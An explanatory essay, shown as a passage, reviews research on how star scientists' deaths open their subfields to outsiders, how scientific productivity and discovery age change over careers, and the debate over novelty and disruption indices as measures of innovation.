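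The shift towards highly cited papers looks more reliable than the rise in the total number of papers by non-collaborators. Sudden deaths provide the better test, because a star who expects to die can wind down projects or groom successors. In the online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues report that non-collaborators' papers rose by 14% after anticipated deaths but by only 3% after sudden ones, and the true effect of sudden deaths could easily be zero. Papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 36% or more after both kinds of death.

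The size of the rise also depends on how the economists set up the comparison. With a single control for each affected subfield, the rise drops to 5% and is no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the smaller sample. If they merge each star's subfields into one, the rise is 28%. Leaving out stars who died of heart attacks, in case the stress of fighting off rivals had contributed to their deaths, makes little difference.

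### Why outsiders had stayed away

There is little evidence that the stars held back rivals by personally blocking their grants or papers, though the philosopher Kevin Zollman says in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) that it is comforting, after a rejection, to imagine an evildoer behind the scenes. Only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and only three edited a journal. Six people cannot have produced the whole effect, and removing them from the sample hardly changes the results.

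This does not completely rule out obstruction by the star scientists, who could have written hostile referee reports, given discouraging advice or influenced hiring. The study has no data on any of these.

To look for other barriers, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median of various characteristics and estimated the rise in papers by outsiders separately for each half. From the fourth row down, the table covers only the subfields of the more highly cited stars.

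| Characteristic | Rise in lower half | Rise in upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's grant funding | 1% | 18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22% | 7% |
| Subfield's citations to itself | 17% | 10% |
| Tendency of coauthors to work together | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
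| Collaborators on grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of subfield's grants | 19% | 9% |

The first three rows suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader. More of them entered the field when the star who died had been more prominent. The economists favour this explanation, in which a scientist considering a new topic sees who dominates it and chooses another, even if the star does nothing to deter them.

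The evidence for deterrence is weaker than it looks in the table. On a rough calculation that treats the two halves as separate samples, the gap for funding is a little over two standard errors, but the gap for citations is only about one and a half and could well be chance. Deterrence should also be strongest around the most famous scientists. Yet for members of the national academies and investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (the "elite of the elite", in the appendix's words), the estimated rise is only 3%. The uncertainty is wide enough to allow a much larger effect, but the estimate does not confirm the prediction.

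Nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away while the star was alive. They may have judged, correctly, that a large and capable laboratory would solve the best problems first. When its head dies, those problems become available and good scientists move in. This would produce the same figures without anyone being intimidated, and it would explain why funding, which pays for large laboratories, shows the clearest gap. The field lost good ideas if outsiders were intimidated, but it may have lost very little if they were avoiding duplicated work.

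The next three rows concern how close-knit a subfield is. Outsiders entered a subfield less often when its papers were on more similar topics, when its papers cited each other more than papers in other subfields did, or when its authors tended to collaborate with the same people. However, the economists report that these differences are not statistically significant.

The last three rows concern gatekeeping by surviving allies. As a group, the star's collaborators were far more likely than the star to hold positions that allowed gatekeeping, because there were many of them. Where they sat on grant panels, wrote editorials (a rough sign of being a journal editor) or held a large share of the subfield's grants, fewer outsiders entered after the death. This pattern fits the idea that a star's circle can keep a field closed for some time after the star dies.

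This pattern does not hold for the less-cited half of the stars, however. Azoulay and colleagues found no notable difference in many of the same comparisons for that half, and outsiders entered more often when the star's coauthors had sat on grant panels. The economists chose to look at the prominent stars after seeing that the main effect was concentrated there. They describe the comparisons as correlations, and deaths do not determine which subfields fall in the upper or lower half of any of these measures. The results therefore give limited support to the possible explanation that only the circle of a very prominent star has something to defend.

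The evidence therefore gives the least support to direct control by the star and the most to deterrence, if deterrence includes sensible avoidance of a strong competitor. Gatekeeping by allies is plausible, but its support is weaker and less consistent than that for deterrence.

### Age and eminence

Some later writers have drawn bolder conclusions from the study. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), for instance, cites it as evidence that conservative forces resist outsiders' ideas and that sometimes only death ends the resistance. This is close to Planck's remark, which described people who refused to change their minds. But the study has no data on beliefs, so it cannot show whether the star opposed the newcomers' ideas or whether collaborators later accepted them.

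The main comparison matches stars who died with living stars of about the same age, so the 8.6% measures the effect of losing an eminent scientist, not the effect of the star's age. Testing whether older stars hold fields back more than younger ones requires comparing deaths at different ages, as the appendix does. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 11% when the star died before 61 and by 1% when the star died at 61 or older.

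If scientists became more obstructive as they aged, the estimate for older stars should be the larger of the two. The difference between the two estimates is uncertain, at about 1.7 standard errors, and the estimate for older stars is compatible with a rise of up to 9%. Still, the result does not support the idea that old scientists in particular block their fields.

Differences in eminence cannot easily explain this result. The stars who died older had, on average, more publications, citations and funding. Since more outsiders seem to enter a field after the death of a more eminent star, the older stars' greater eminence alone should have led to more entry after their deaths, but there was apparently less. In this sample, a star's standing seems to have kept outsiders away, and age may have weakened that effect. A commenter on *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?*, a 2019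 online discussion, reached a similar view from experience of neuroscience, attributing the problem largely to social factors rather than to stars becoming less productive with age.

The deaths of older stars might matter less because of retirement. A star who dies at 72 is compared with living stars of about the same age, many of whom will soon close their laboratories, and for much of the period American universities could still make professors retire at a fixed age. A star who dies at 50 would otherwise have stayed for decades. The small effect at older ages might therefore mean that retirement has much the same effect on a field as death. The older scientists in the sample were also all still active, and they may have been more open to new work than others of their age.

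The study also does not show that the stars were wrong or out of date. Azoulay and colleagues compared the references and keywords in each star's last papers with those in other papers in the same subfield, to see who was using more recent work. Among the highly cited stars, the rise in papers by outsiders was larger where the star had been ahead of the subfield, by all three measures. On one measure, the rise was 21% where the star had been ahead and 7% where the star had been behind. If stars had been clinging to old ideas and keeping better ones out, the rise should have been larger where they were behind. The rise was also about twice as large in subfields where activity had been slowing before the death, so the typical case may be a capable, up-to-date leader in a slowing subfield.

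The newcomers added new ideas to the subfield but made little of the older work obsolete. The economists scored papers on the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Newcomers published more papers with mid-range scores, but no more among the most disruptive 5%.

Planck also expected the change to come from "a new generation". The membership of the affected subfields did change, but the newcomers were mostly experienced scientists who switched topics rather than newly trained ones. However, scientists who later joined a national academy or became Howard Hughes investigators increased their papers in these subfields by about 23%, more than other authors did. Some of the newcomers were therefore at an early stage of very successful careers.

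### Whether science gains

In the abstract of their 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". They dropped that sentence from the published 2019 article and called the implications for social welfare ambiguous, but the harsher view still appeared in public summaries. According to the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), leaders who reach the top may overstay their welcome. Pierre Azoulay used the same phrase in Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, but also said that the conclusion was not "that stars are bad".

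Azoulay and colleagues are right to be cautious about whether a star's death benefits science overall. The subfield gains highly cited papers from outsiders, but other subfields lose the papers those outsiders would otherwise have written, and the star's coauthors publish less for years. The field also loses the star's own future work, which none of the estimates include. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant leader may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions let researchers build on each other's results. The hope of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. Comparing subfields after a death cannot measure either benefit.

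### Other fields and later work

All the evidence so far comes from American biomedicine, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison of outsiders and collaborators in another discipline. Azoulay and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would be the same. In particle physics, the people who control the accelerator also control the field, so insiders would probably succeed a dead leader. In pure mathematics, where people often work alone, outsiders may have had less to fear. The closest check within medicine is research that relies on large clinical trials, which also need expensive shared facilities. The rise there was about 9%, similar to the rest, but the sample was small.

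Other economists, including Alexander Oettl and Xavier Jaravel, have also used deaths to study the loss of a colleague, but they concentrated on collaborators. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) is not an independent test, because it reuses the subfields from the 2019 study to investigate a different question and adjusts for a star's death.

*Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force* tracked citations to articles by 720 elite life scientists who died prematurely. The articles saw a lasting increase in citations after the scientists died, probably because former associates put more effort into promoting the work once its author no longer could. Outsiders also bring in papers that owe little to the star, so the field moves on only in part.

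In January 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, raised a formal barrier to newcomers by tightening its requirement that they obtain an endorsement. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) estimates that entry by newcomers then fell by 49% in both quantitative biology and economics, and by 21% in computer science. In physics and mathematics it fell by about 6%, which could be chance. The rule had nothing to do with eminent scientists, and some of the newcomers turned away may have published elsewhere. But in the fields where entry fell most, the drop was several times larger than the 8.6% rise that follows the death of a star scientist.

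## How productivity and major discoveries vary with age

Studies of what follows an eminent scientist's death leave out the work the scientist would have done had they lived. The value of that work depends on how a scientist's research changes with age. Researchers have tested the claim that older scientists produce less by measuring how many papers a scientist publishes each year, how much impact the average paper has (usually counted in citations), and how old the scientist is when their best work appears.

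These measures can move in different directions. A chemist might publish two papers a year at 30, each collecting 40 citations, and six a year at 55, each collecting 20. Output would have tripled and average impact halved, while the citations earned by a year's work would have risen from 80 to 120. The chemist's best paper could have appeared at any age from 30 to 55.

### The classic age curve

The psychologist Harvey Lehman made the link between age and great work a standard topic with *Age and Achievement* (1953). He recorded the age at which people made their best-known contributions and plotted how many came at each age. Curves of this kind usually rise steeply through the twenties and thirties, peak in the late thirties or early forties, and then fall slowly.

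Another psychologist, Dean Keith Simonton, proposed a mathematical explanation. A scientist starts with a fixed stock of potential ideas. Each year the scientist begins work on a share *a* of the remaining stock and completes a share *b* of the ideas in progress. Output at career age *t* is then:

output = *c*(e^(−*at*) − e^(−*bt*))

Here *c* is a constant that reflects the size of the initial stock. With Simonton's typical values of 0.04 for *a* and 0.05 for *b*, output peaks after about 22 years and is still about 80% of its peak after 40 years. Output depends on career age, so someone who starts at 35 should peak in their late fifties. In the model, output declines because scientists use up their ideas, and there is no assumption that older scientists are stubborn. Other researchers have attributed the decline to weakening mental abilities or to competition from younger people with better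 training.

### Great discoveries have moved later

In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones dated the key research of nearly all the 547 people who won Nobel Prizes in the sciences and economics between 1901 and 2003, and added 286 notable inventors to his sample. People in their thirties made 42% of these advances, people in their forties 30%, and people over 50 about 14%. Only 7% came at or before age 26, the age at which Einstein and Paul Dirac made major contributions.

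The average age rose by about six years over the century, or eight after Jones allowed for field and country of birth. An aging research workforce could account for some of this rise, even if individuals did not change. Suppose a 30-year-old is twice as likely as a 50-year-old to make a great discovery in a given year. If there are equal numbers of both, the 30-year-olds make two-thirds of the discoveries. If the 50-year-olds come to outnumber them three to one, the younger group's share drops to 40%.

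Using American census data, Jones attributed about 40% of the trend to the ageing population and the rest to innovators starting research later. Jones estimated that great innovators typically became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, and that the age of peak ability rose from about 30 to nearly 40. Productivity after middle age hardly changed, so the later start shortened careers and, other things equal, reduced a person's lifetime potential for great work by about 30%.

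Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, looked more closely at 525 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. The table gives their average age when they did the prize-winning work:

| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Increase in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

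The later averages have standard errors of about three years, so the order of the fields is uncertain, but all three clearly rose. In physics, the share of prize-winning work done by people aged 40 or under rose from 60% before 1905 to 78% in the early 1930s, then fell to 19% by 2000. The peak came just after the development of quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg produced a version of the theory at 23, and Dirac and Wolfgang Pauli did prize-winning work at about the same age.

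### The burden of knowledge

Jones explains the later start by what economists call the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. If one generation needs to know A, B and C to discover D, the next may have to learn D as well. Its members can study for longer, or they can specialise and learn a narrower part of the subject. Jones writes this as:

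training time = breadth of expertise × distance to the frontier

The equation lets us infer the distance to the frontier, which nobody can measure directly. For example, if training lengthens from six years to eight and breadth shrinks by a fifth, the distance has grown by two-thirds. Jones found both changes among ordinary American inventors between 1975 and 2000. Their age at first patent rose at a rate of six years per century. They also came to work in larger teams and switch less often between areas of technology, which suggests narrower expertise.

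When a world war interrupted future laureates' training, they apparently had to make it up rather than skip it. Those who were between their first and final degrees when a war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, though Jones found little such delay for the First.

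Quantum mechanics also fits the account, because it made some old knowledge less necessary. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew too little classical electromagnetism, then transformed physics within four years. Physicists of the period also earned their doctorates younger. But Jones and Weinberg point out that theoretical work was unusually common at the time, and theorists do their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier than experimenters. The young physicists of the 1920s may therefore have owed their success partly to doing theoretical work.

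The length of formal education explains only part of the trend. Laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about four years per century. In Jones and Weinberg's data, each extra year before the degree is associated with a discovery only 0.3 years later, so four extra years would account for a delay of little more than one year. Training after the doctorate and institutional factors may explain some of the gap. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, cite NIH figures showing that researchers with doctorates received their first major grant at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004.

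Jones replies that prize-winning economists, who rarely need large grants, have also been getting older. But Weinberg and David Galenson find in *Creative Careers* that many economics laureates peaked well before 30. They argue that investment in skills can help explain some of these careers but not others.

### Middle-aged discoverers and busy older professors

Kuhn suggested that the people who invent new paradigms are nearly always very young or new to their field. In the early 2000s, the philosopher K. Brad Wray challenged the emphasis on youth, finding that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of significant discoveries. His finding conflicts more with the popular image of the young genius than with Lehman's curve, which peaked around 40.

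Gingras and colleagues found stronger evidence against a long decline. They examined the publications of about 13,600 university professors in Quebec between 2000 and 2007. Output rose sharply between the ages of 28 and 40 and more slowly until 50. Among professors who were still publishing, it then stayed at roughly three papers a year until retirement.

Average impact per paper fell until professors reached their early fifties, then rose. The number of highly cited papers per active professor rose until age 70. Gingras and colleagues conclude that productive professors in mid-career write no fewer important papers, but also write many that are less important, which lowers their average impact.

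These figures compare professors of different ages during the same eight years, so they do not show how anyone's output changed over a career. A productive 65-year-old in 2005 may have been more productive at 45. The results for active professors also leave out those who had stopped publishing. When Gingras and colleagues included everyone, output fell slowly after 50.

### The random-impact rule

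A scientist's best paper could appear in mid-career because the scientist writes the most papers then. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested this in seven disciplines in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and noted where each scientist's most-cited paper fell in the sequence of their papers. Then they shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed.

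When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of the papers in scientists' careers, the shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones. The most-cited paper was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence, a pattern they call the random-impact rule. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won one for work published after Yale had forced him to retire.

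Under the rule, the chance that a scientist's best paper falls in a given period is the number of papers from that period divided by the career total. Take a scientist who publishes 10 papers in the first decade, 30 in the second and 10 in the third:

| Decade | Papers | Chance that it contains the best paper |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| Second | 30 | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Third | 10 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

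If a scientist writes 50 papers, each with the same 2% chance of being the best, their best paper is most likely to come from the decade when they publish the most, even if their talent never changes. For scientists who publish most in the middle decade of their careers, the dates of their best papers would therefore show a strong peak in that decade and a steep decline afterward. Real careers show this pattern. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, and Sinatra and colleagues could explain the timing entirely by changes in output.

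Their model still allows for differences in ability between scientists. It treats a paper's citations as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is a scientist's lasting ability to improve on a project and *p* is the project's potential, which is largely a matter of luck. They estimate that the variance of log *p* is 0.93 and that of log *Q* is 0.21, with no correlation between the two. Luck therefore accounts for about 82% of the variation between individual papers (0.93 ÷ 1.14), so a few unsuccessful papers from a 60-year-old are weak evidence of decline.

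Later studies have found exceptions to the rule. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms it for a broad population of scientists, but not for a sample of American faculty on the path to tenure. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) reports that Nobel laureates' prize-winning papers do not fall at random in their careers, while their other most-cited papers do. Nobel committees honour only living people, often decades after the work, so discoveries made late in life are less likely to win a prize. The rule concerns citations, but *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) finds that a scientist's most disruptive paper is not randomly timed.

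### Runs of success and the variety of careers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* that a scientist's successes tend to cluster. Among 20,040 scientists, the two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. Liu and colleagues fitted a model in which a scientist's typical impact rises during a hot streak and then falls back. About 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, and most of those had only one. Hot streaks typically lasted 3.7 years and started at random points in a career. Scientists did not publish more than usual during them.

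Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, dispute the timing of these runs of success. They suspect that Liu and colleagues' method, which averages over neighbouring papers, can make a single success look like a run. They instead searched more than 100,000 careers for actual clusters of highly cited papers. Single successes were spread evenly, as the random-impact rule predicts, but runs were more common near the beginning and end of a career.

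Early runs usually involved close work with a few people, while late ones often involved teams of ten or more. A late run may therefore depend a good deal on the resources and colleagues a senior scientist can bring together. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general loss of creativity after mid-career.

Averages can also hide how much scientists differ. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), Samuel Way and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the yearly output of each of more than 2,000 computer scientists in the United States and Canada. Only about 20% followed the expected pattern of early growth and then slow decline.

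*Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023) partly supports the traditional curve. It sorts careers into six types, and almost three-quarters of careers show either steady growth or the traditional rise and fall. The traditional shape fit 65% of senior researchers but a much smaller share of younger ones. A researcher ten years into a career has had little time to decline, so samples with many young people make the traditional curve look rarer than it may turn out to be. Few researchers whose output rose at first kept it rising.

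### When weaker researchers leave

Comparisons between younger and older scientists are also misleading if the less successful ones leave research early. In this invented field, half of the researchers are stronger and half weaker, and everyone publishes at the same rate:

| | Citations per paper, early career | Citations per paper, late career |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 40 | 34 |
| Weaker half | 20 | Have left |
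| Average of those publishing | 30 | 34 |

The average rises by four citations although nobody has improved and everyone who stayed has declined. This is selective attrition.

Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million biomedical papers published between 1980 and 2009. When they simply compared authors at different career ages, citations rose slightly at first and then fell. Last authors, who usually lead the laboratory, reached their citation peak 11 to 15 years after their first publication.

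Yu and colleagues then compared each author's papers with other papers by the same author in the same position on the author list. The initial rise disappeared. Last authors in their first five years of publishing received about 14 more citations per paper than they did after more than 30 years. For first authors, who usually do most of the experiments and writing, the difference was 19. The average paper received 29.5 citations, so these declines equal 48% and 65% of the average. (They are not percentage falls from a scientist's own starting level, which would be smaller if young authors started above the average.)

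In 88% of 289 large subfields, last authors' citations were highest in their first five years. Supervising weaker students does not seem to explain the decline, because it remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for the first author's identity and the number of papers a scientist was writing. Citations also declined for first authors, who do not usually run the laboratory.

However, the size of the decline depends on an assumption about time. Yu and colleagues first subtracted the average for each year and subfield, so they compared scientists with others publishing in the same subfield that year. If each new cohort is better trained and writes better papers, the average rises every year, and a scientist whose papers stay equally good will appear to decline. Following individuals does not remove this problem, which is the same one of separating age, cohort and period. Some of the decline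 could therefore reflect stronger competition.

The number of papers, by contrast, peaked 31 to 35 years into a career in the simple comparison between authors, and 21 to 25 years in when Yu and colleagues compared each scientist only with themselves at other career stages. Citations to a scientist's best paper in each five-year period stayed roughly level for much of the career and fell towards the end, partly because scientists published less by then.

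This conflicts with the random-impact rule. If every paper had the same chance of success, publishing more papers should improve a scientist's best one. In Yu and colleagues' data, the best paper stayed level as output grew, which suggests that each later paper had a lower chance. Differences in field and citation measures might explain the disagreement, but selective attrition cannot, because Sinatra and colleagues also compared papers within the same career. For biomedicine, the evidence favours a real decline in average impact relative to contemporaries, with a much smaller change in a scientist's best work until late in the career.

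### Output and openness to new ideas

A decline in a scientist's output or impact with age is weak evidence of entrenchment. Entrenchment could cause one, for instance if the scientist kept working on a problem that colleagues had good reason to abandon, but so could administration or poor health, and Simonton's model produces a similar decline from a shrinking stock of ideas. The rising age of discovery is even weaker evidence. If Jones is right, scientists make great discoveries later because they spend longer learning what others have found.

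The literature that scientists use is more closely related to their openness to new ideas. Gingras and colleagues found that professors cited increasingly recent work until about age 40, and increasingly old work after that. Yu and colleagues found that scientists used older ideas and references as their careers went on. Entrenchment may explain some of this, but scientists may also read less or have good reasons to prefer older work. When Yu and colleagues controlled for these differences, the decline in citations to scientists' papers hardly changed, so failure to keep up with new work seems to explain little of that decline.

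Established scientists can also turn to new work quickly when their field changes. Jones and Weinberg followed individual physicists through the quantum revolution and found that they too shifted towards citing recent papers, most strongly around 1920. Young people joining the field therefore don't fully explain its shift. The established physicists may not have accepted the papers they cited, but they were at least paying attention to new research.

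High output doesn't prove that a scientist is open to new ideas either, since a 60-year-old can publish six papers a year by working out the details of a theory learned at 25. In Bao and colleagues' study of machine-learning researchers, those who published more before deep learning took off stayed closer to their old topics afterwards.

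## How novelty and disruption vary over a career

Researchers have also tried to measure what kind of contribution a paper makes, which counts of papers and citations do not show. They mostly use two measures, novelty and disruption, which seem to move in opposite directions over a career.

### Two measures of new work

In citation studies, novelty means linking earlier work that had not been linked before. Researchers calculate it from a paper's reference list. A biologist's paper is novel in this sense if it cites research on both protein folding and telephone networks, and hardly anyone has cited those subjects together. The score can be calculated on the day of publication and does not depend on whether anybody finds the link useful.

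Disruption depends on what later authors do. For a given paper, called the focal paper, the formula for the disruption index is:

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

- *i* is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- *j* is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- *k* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

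Suppose these numbers are 60, 20 and 20. Then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, when nobody cites the references any more. Researchers usually count citations over a fixed period, such as the five years used in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026).

The disruption score is based on the idea that a paper has replaced its predecessors if later authors no longer need to cite them. A paper can score high on novelty and low on disruption, or vice versa. For example, an article that connects two old theories for the first time is novel, but its disruption score will be negative if most people who cite it also cite the two theories.

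### More novelty and less disruption

In *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (*Science*, May 2026), the largest study of both measures, Cui, Lin and colleagues found that novelty rises with career age while disruption falls. The study covers 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, according to a University of Chicago press release, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026).

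They also followed 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. The probability of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% started at around 25% and fell sharply with career age in every field. These scientists all stayed in research, so the departure of more disruptive scientists cannot explain the fall.

The references in scientists' papers also get older, on average by about one month for each year of a career, or two and a half years over 30 years. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first paper. This fits the idea of a first paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and standards for what makes a good problem that a researcher learns on entering a field.

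Senior scientists seem to pass on the habit of citing older work. Cui and colleagues compared preprints with the published versions of the same papers and concluded that older reviewers push authors towards older references. They found a similar influence within research groups.

James Evans, who co-authored the study, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". His co-author Lingfei Wu told Pittwire that ageing people are "not less creative, they are just creative differently", because they have more knowledge to combine. Wu's description fits the evidence better, since neither measure shows whether a scientist has considered a new idea and rejected it.

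Longer reference lists could also explain the rise in novelty. A paper with 20 references contains 190 pairs of references, and a paper with 40 contains 780. If senior scientists cite more papers per article, they have more chances to include an unusual pair, even if they think no more adventurously than before.

Team size might explain part of the fall in disruption. Large teams tend to write papers with lower disruption scores, and scientists often work in larger teams later in their careers. A 60-year-old who heads a laboratory of fifteen also shares credit for every paper with younger colleagues, so each paper's score reflects the group's work as much as the leader's.

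### Criticism of younger authors

Evans's remark about fighting new ideas draws on a different kind of evidence, from the team's earlier preprint. In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) used software to classify about 236 million citations by the words around them. They treated a citation as critical if the author compared or contrasted the cited work with something else.

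The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over the first thirty years of a career. Critics also tended to be more senior than the people they criticised. This imbalance disappeared when Cui and colleagues randomly shuffled the critical citations between papers.

"Critical" is a strong word for these citations, because a chemist who writes that a new catalyst works faster than an earlier one is making a comparison and may admire the earlier work. A paper with more references also has more chances to include a comparison. The 2026 study's team used a narrower definition, in which the author must challenge or question the cited work or express a different view. One trained annotator labelled 20,000 examples by hand, and a second regularly checked samples. Two senior scientists then reviewed 100 labels and judged 89% accurate.

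Criticism of new work is a sign of entrenchment only if it goes beyond the evidence. Einstein spent much of his later life raising paradoxes against quantum mechanics. Physicists later observed some of the effects he had thought absurd, which strengthened the theory.

Among the preprint's sample of about a million scientists with careers of at least twenty years, those who worked with younger co-authors, moved to a new institution or took up new topics cited newer work than their peers. The age of the work they cited rose faster for scientists whose most-cited paper came in their first five years than for those whose most-cited paper came after year twenty.

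These are only correlations, and a scientist who already enjoys new ideas is probably more likely to change topic and attract young collaborators. Moving a reluctant professor to another university might therefore not have the same effect. Changing topic also makes some new references almost unavoidable. Still, the differences suggest that growing older is not the only reason scientists cite older work as their careers go on.

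In their preprint, Cui and colleagues report a similar pattern for whole fields. Fields with a larger share of scientists at least twenty years into their careers took up new topics more slowly. They also tested which change tended to come first, and found that a field's ageing predicted slower topic turnover much better than slower turnover predicted ageing. They acknowledge that this cannot identify the cause. For example, some fields may run short of promising new questions and hire fewer young people once funders notice.

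### The end of mandatory retirement

Until the end of 1993, American law allowed universities to require professors to retire at 70. Cui and colleagues used the change in law to test whether older scientists cause a field to rely on older work. They compared the age of references in papers by American and British scientists before and after, and concluded that ending mandatory retirement caused a lasting shift towards older literature in the United States.

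The change came from legislation, although Steimer attributes it to a Supreme Court ruling. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) explains that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 at first exempted university professors. Later amendments raised their minimum compulsory retirement age to 70, and then abolished compulsory retirement from January 1994.

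The difference matters for the test, because professors and universities knew about an amendment before it took effect and could have changed their plans early. The law also affected fewer people than one might expect. Some universities had never had a retirement age, others made exceptions, and only about half of the professors employed at 65 were still employed at 69, both before and after the change. The law's main effect was to eliminate the spikes in retirement at 70 and 71.

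The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the estimated effect is small. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years.

In another respect, 0.3 years is surprisingly large. If references age by one month per career year, the average American author's career age would have to rise by about 3.6 years to produce that effect. If each professor who stayed past 70 had 30 more years of experience than the author who would otherwise have taken their place, those professors would have to make up about 12% of all authors by 1999. That is hard to believe, because half of their colleagues had left by 69 anyway. The law could have had such an effect only if the professors who stayed also changed what many other people cited, or if something else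 was making American references older.

Larrègue and Gingras favour the second possibility. They extended the comparison and found that references had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994, with no visible break in that year. In the data Cui and colleagues used, the two countries began to diverge around 1989. In the Web of Science, a more carefully curated database, they barely differ. From 1995 to 2024, references were on average 10 years old in American papers and 9.9 in British ones.

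Larrègue and Gingras also note that the two countries' trends have a correlation of 0.97, but this adds little because any two steadily rising series will be highly correlated, even if one rises slightly faster. The lack of a break in 1994 is better evidence against the causal claim. Given that and the small number of professors affected, the claim is weakly supported.

Retirement rules are only one reason the scientific workforce has aged. Fons-Rosen and colleagues studied American chemistry departments, where the average age rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. In their model, changes in hiring account for about half the increase. In the 1960s, universities hired three new chemists for each one who retired. They hired far fewer afterward, while the large group from the 1960s grew older.

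### What the disruption index measures

Larrègue and Gingras have a more basic objection to the whole finding about disruption, which is that the index records how people cite. Researchers who cite a paper may leave out its references because the paper has made them obsolete, but also because they have never read them or because a journal limits the length of the reference list.

Some invented cases show how much the score can vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of an idea:

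| Case | *i* | *j* | *k* | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| The same, but with famous references | 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| A paper with three citations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A paper whose references are missing from the database | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second case, later authors treat the focal paper exactly as in the first, but many others cite its references for their own purposes, and the score falls by nine-tenths. The third case, Larrègue and Gingras's own example, is a paper with three citations. It scores almost as high as the paper in the first row, though nobody would call it a revolution in its field.

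Cui and colleagues reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States. Larrègue and Gingras used the same data to label the top-ranked countries, which the published figure had left unnamed. Iraq ranked first and Nigeria second, while India was 26th and China 66th.

| Country | Average career age | Papers with a positive disruption score |
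|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 5.2 years | 57.5% |
| Nigeria | 5.5 years | 56% |
| China | 5.4 years | 26.9% |

Scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China have almost the same average career age, but the share of disruptive papers is about twice as high in Iraq and Nigeria as in China, so age cannot explain the gap. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the disruption index may reflect the habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones. The ten countries ranked highest for disruption had an average of about 2,600 authors each, compared with about 40,000 for the ten ranked lowest.

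They also object to treating disruption as the same thing in every discipline. Sociologists still cite Karl Marx and Émile Durkheim constantly, and it is not obvious that sociology would be more innovative if they stopped.

The critique is convincing about countries, but it weakens the result for individual careers less. A physicist followed from 30 to 65 usually stays in the same discipline and often in the same country, so national and disciplinary habits cannot explain why the scores of that physicist's papers fall. The papers, or how others cite them, do change with career age. Larrègue and Gingras accept that younger and older researchers use references differently. The dispute is over whether this difference has anything to do with overturning established ideas.

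### Foundations and tools

Evans, one of the authors of the ageing study, has also helped to take the index apart. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, sorted citations into three kinds. For every later paper that cites the focal paper, they looked at what else it cites:

- The citation is foundational if the later paper cites more of the work that followed the focal paper than of the work the focal paper built on.
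- It is extensional if the later paper cites more of the work the focal paper built on.
- It is generalizing if the later paper cites neither.

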